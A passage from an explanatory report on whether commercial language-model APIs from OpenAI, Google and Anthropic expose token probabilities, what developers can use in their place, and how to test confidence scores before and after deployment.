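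In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 and obtained the probability of each chosen token. Requesting two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors with GPT-5.2 and 5.4, though one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. A program needs these alternatives to compare "Yes" with "No" or to rescale an answer's probability across several options. GPT-4o, whose likelihoods Xia and colleagues tested, will shut down on 14 January 2027.

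Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). According to a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, they are intentionally no longer available for the 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working for version 2.5 as well.

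Merdjanovska and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service do not return token probabilities. They say the same of OpenAI, but that claim is too broad given the results for GPT-5.1 to 5.4.

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can read every probability. Those who depend on a closed model can use stated confidence or sampling. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about as well when they calculated it from each group's share of the samples instead of the model's probabilities. An open model can also score the closed model's answers, as in the experiments of Kapoor and colleagues and of Li, Liu and colleagues.

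### Checks before and after deployment

A test of a confidence score should use the same prompt, chat template and sampling settings as the working system. Kim and Kang showed how much the preceding text can change a likelihood, while in the insurance workflow, lowering every agent's temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the estimated chance of success from 59% to 87%.

The test also needs labelled answers that were not used to choose the threshold or fit a curve. They should include a random sample of answers above the threshold, because checking only those below it doesn't show how often the others are wrong. A hundred answers with scores near 0.95 are just enough to expose the problem in the example with human checks. If 80 are right, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so even the upper end of the range, 88%, is below the required 90%.

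Overall results can hide errors that cancel out, so the developer should also compare short answers with long ones and well-known subjects with obscure ones. Suppose answers marked 0.92 are right 92% of the time overall, but the short ones are right 99% of the time and the long ones 85%. The score looks calibrated, yet each unchecked long answer costs 15 on average, when checking it would cost 10. The developer can sort subjects by popularity using page views or the number of Wikipedia editions with an article on the subject.

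Developers need to retest the scores whenever they change models, even if the new model is more accurate, because further training can shift the scores or change their order. They also need a fallback in case the service stops providing scores. One developer reported on Google's forum that the service had started rejecting requests for token probabilities for a classifier, although the same code had worked the day before.
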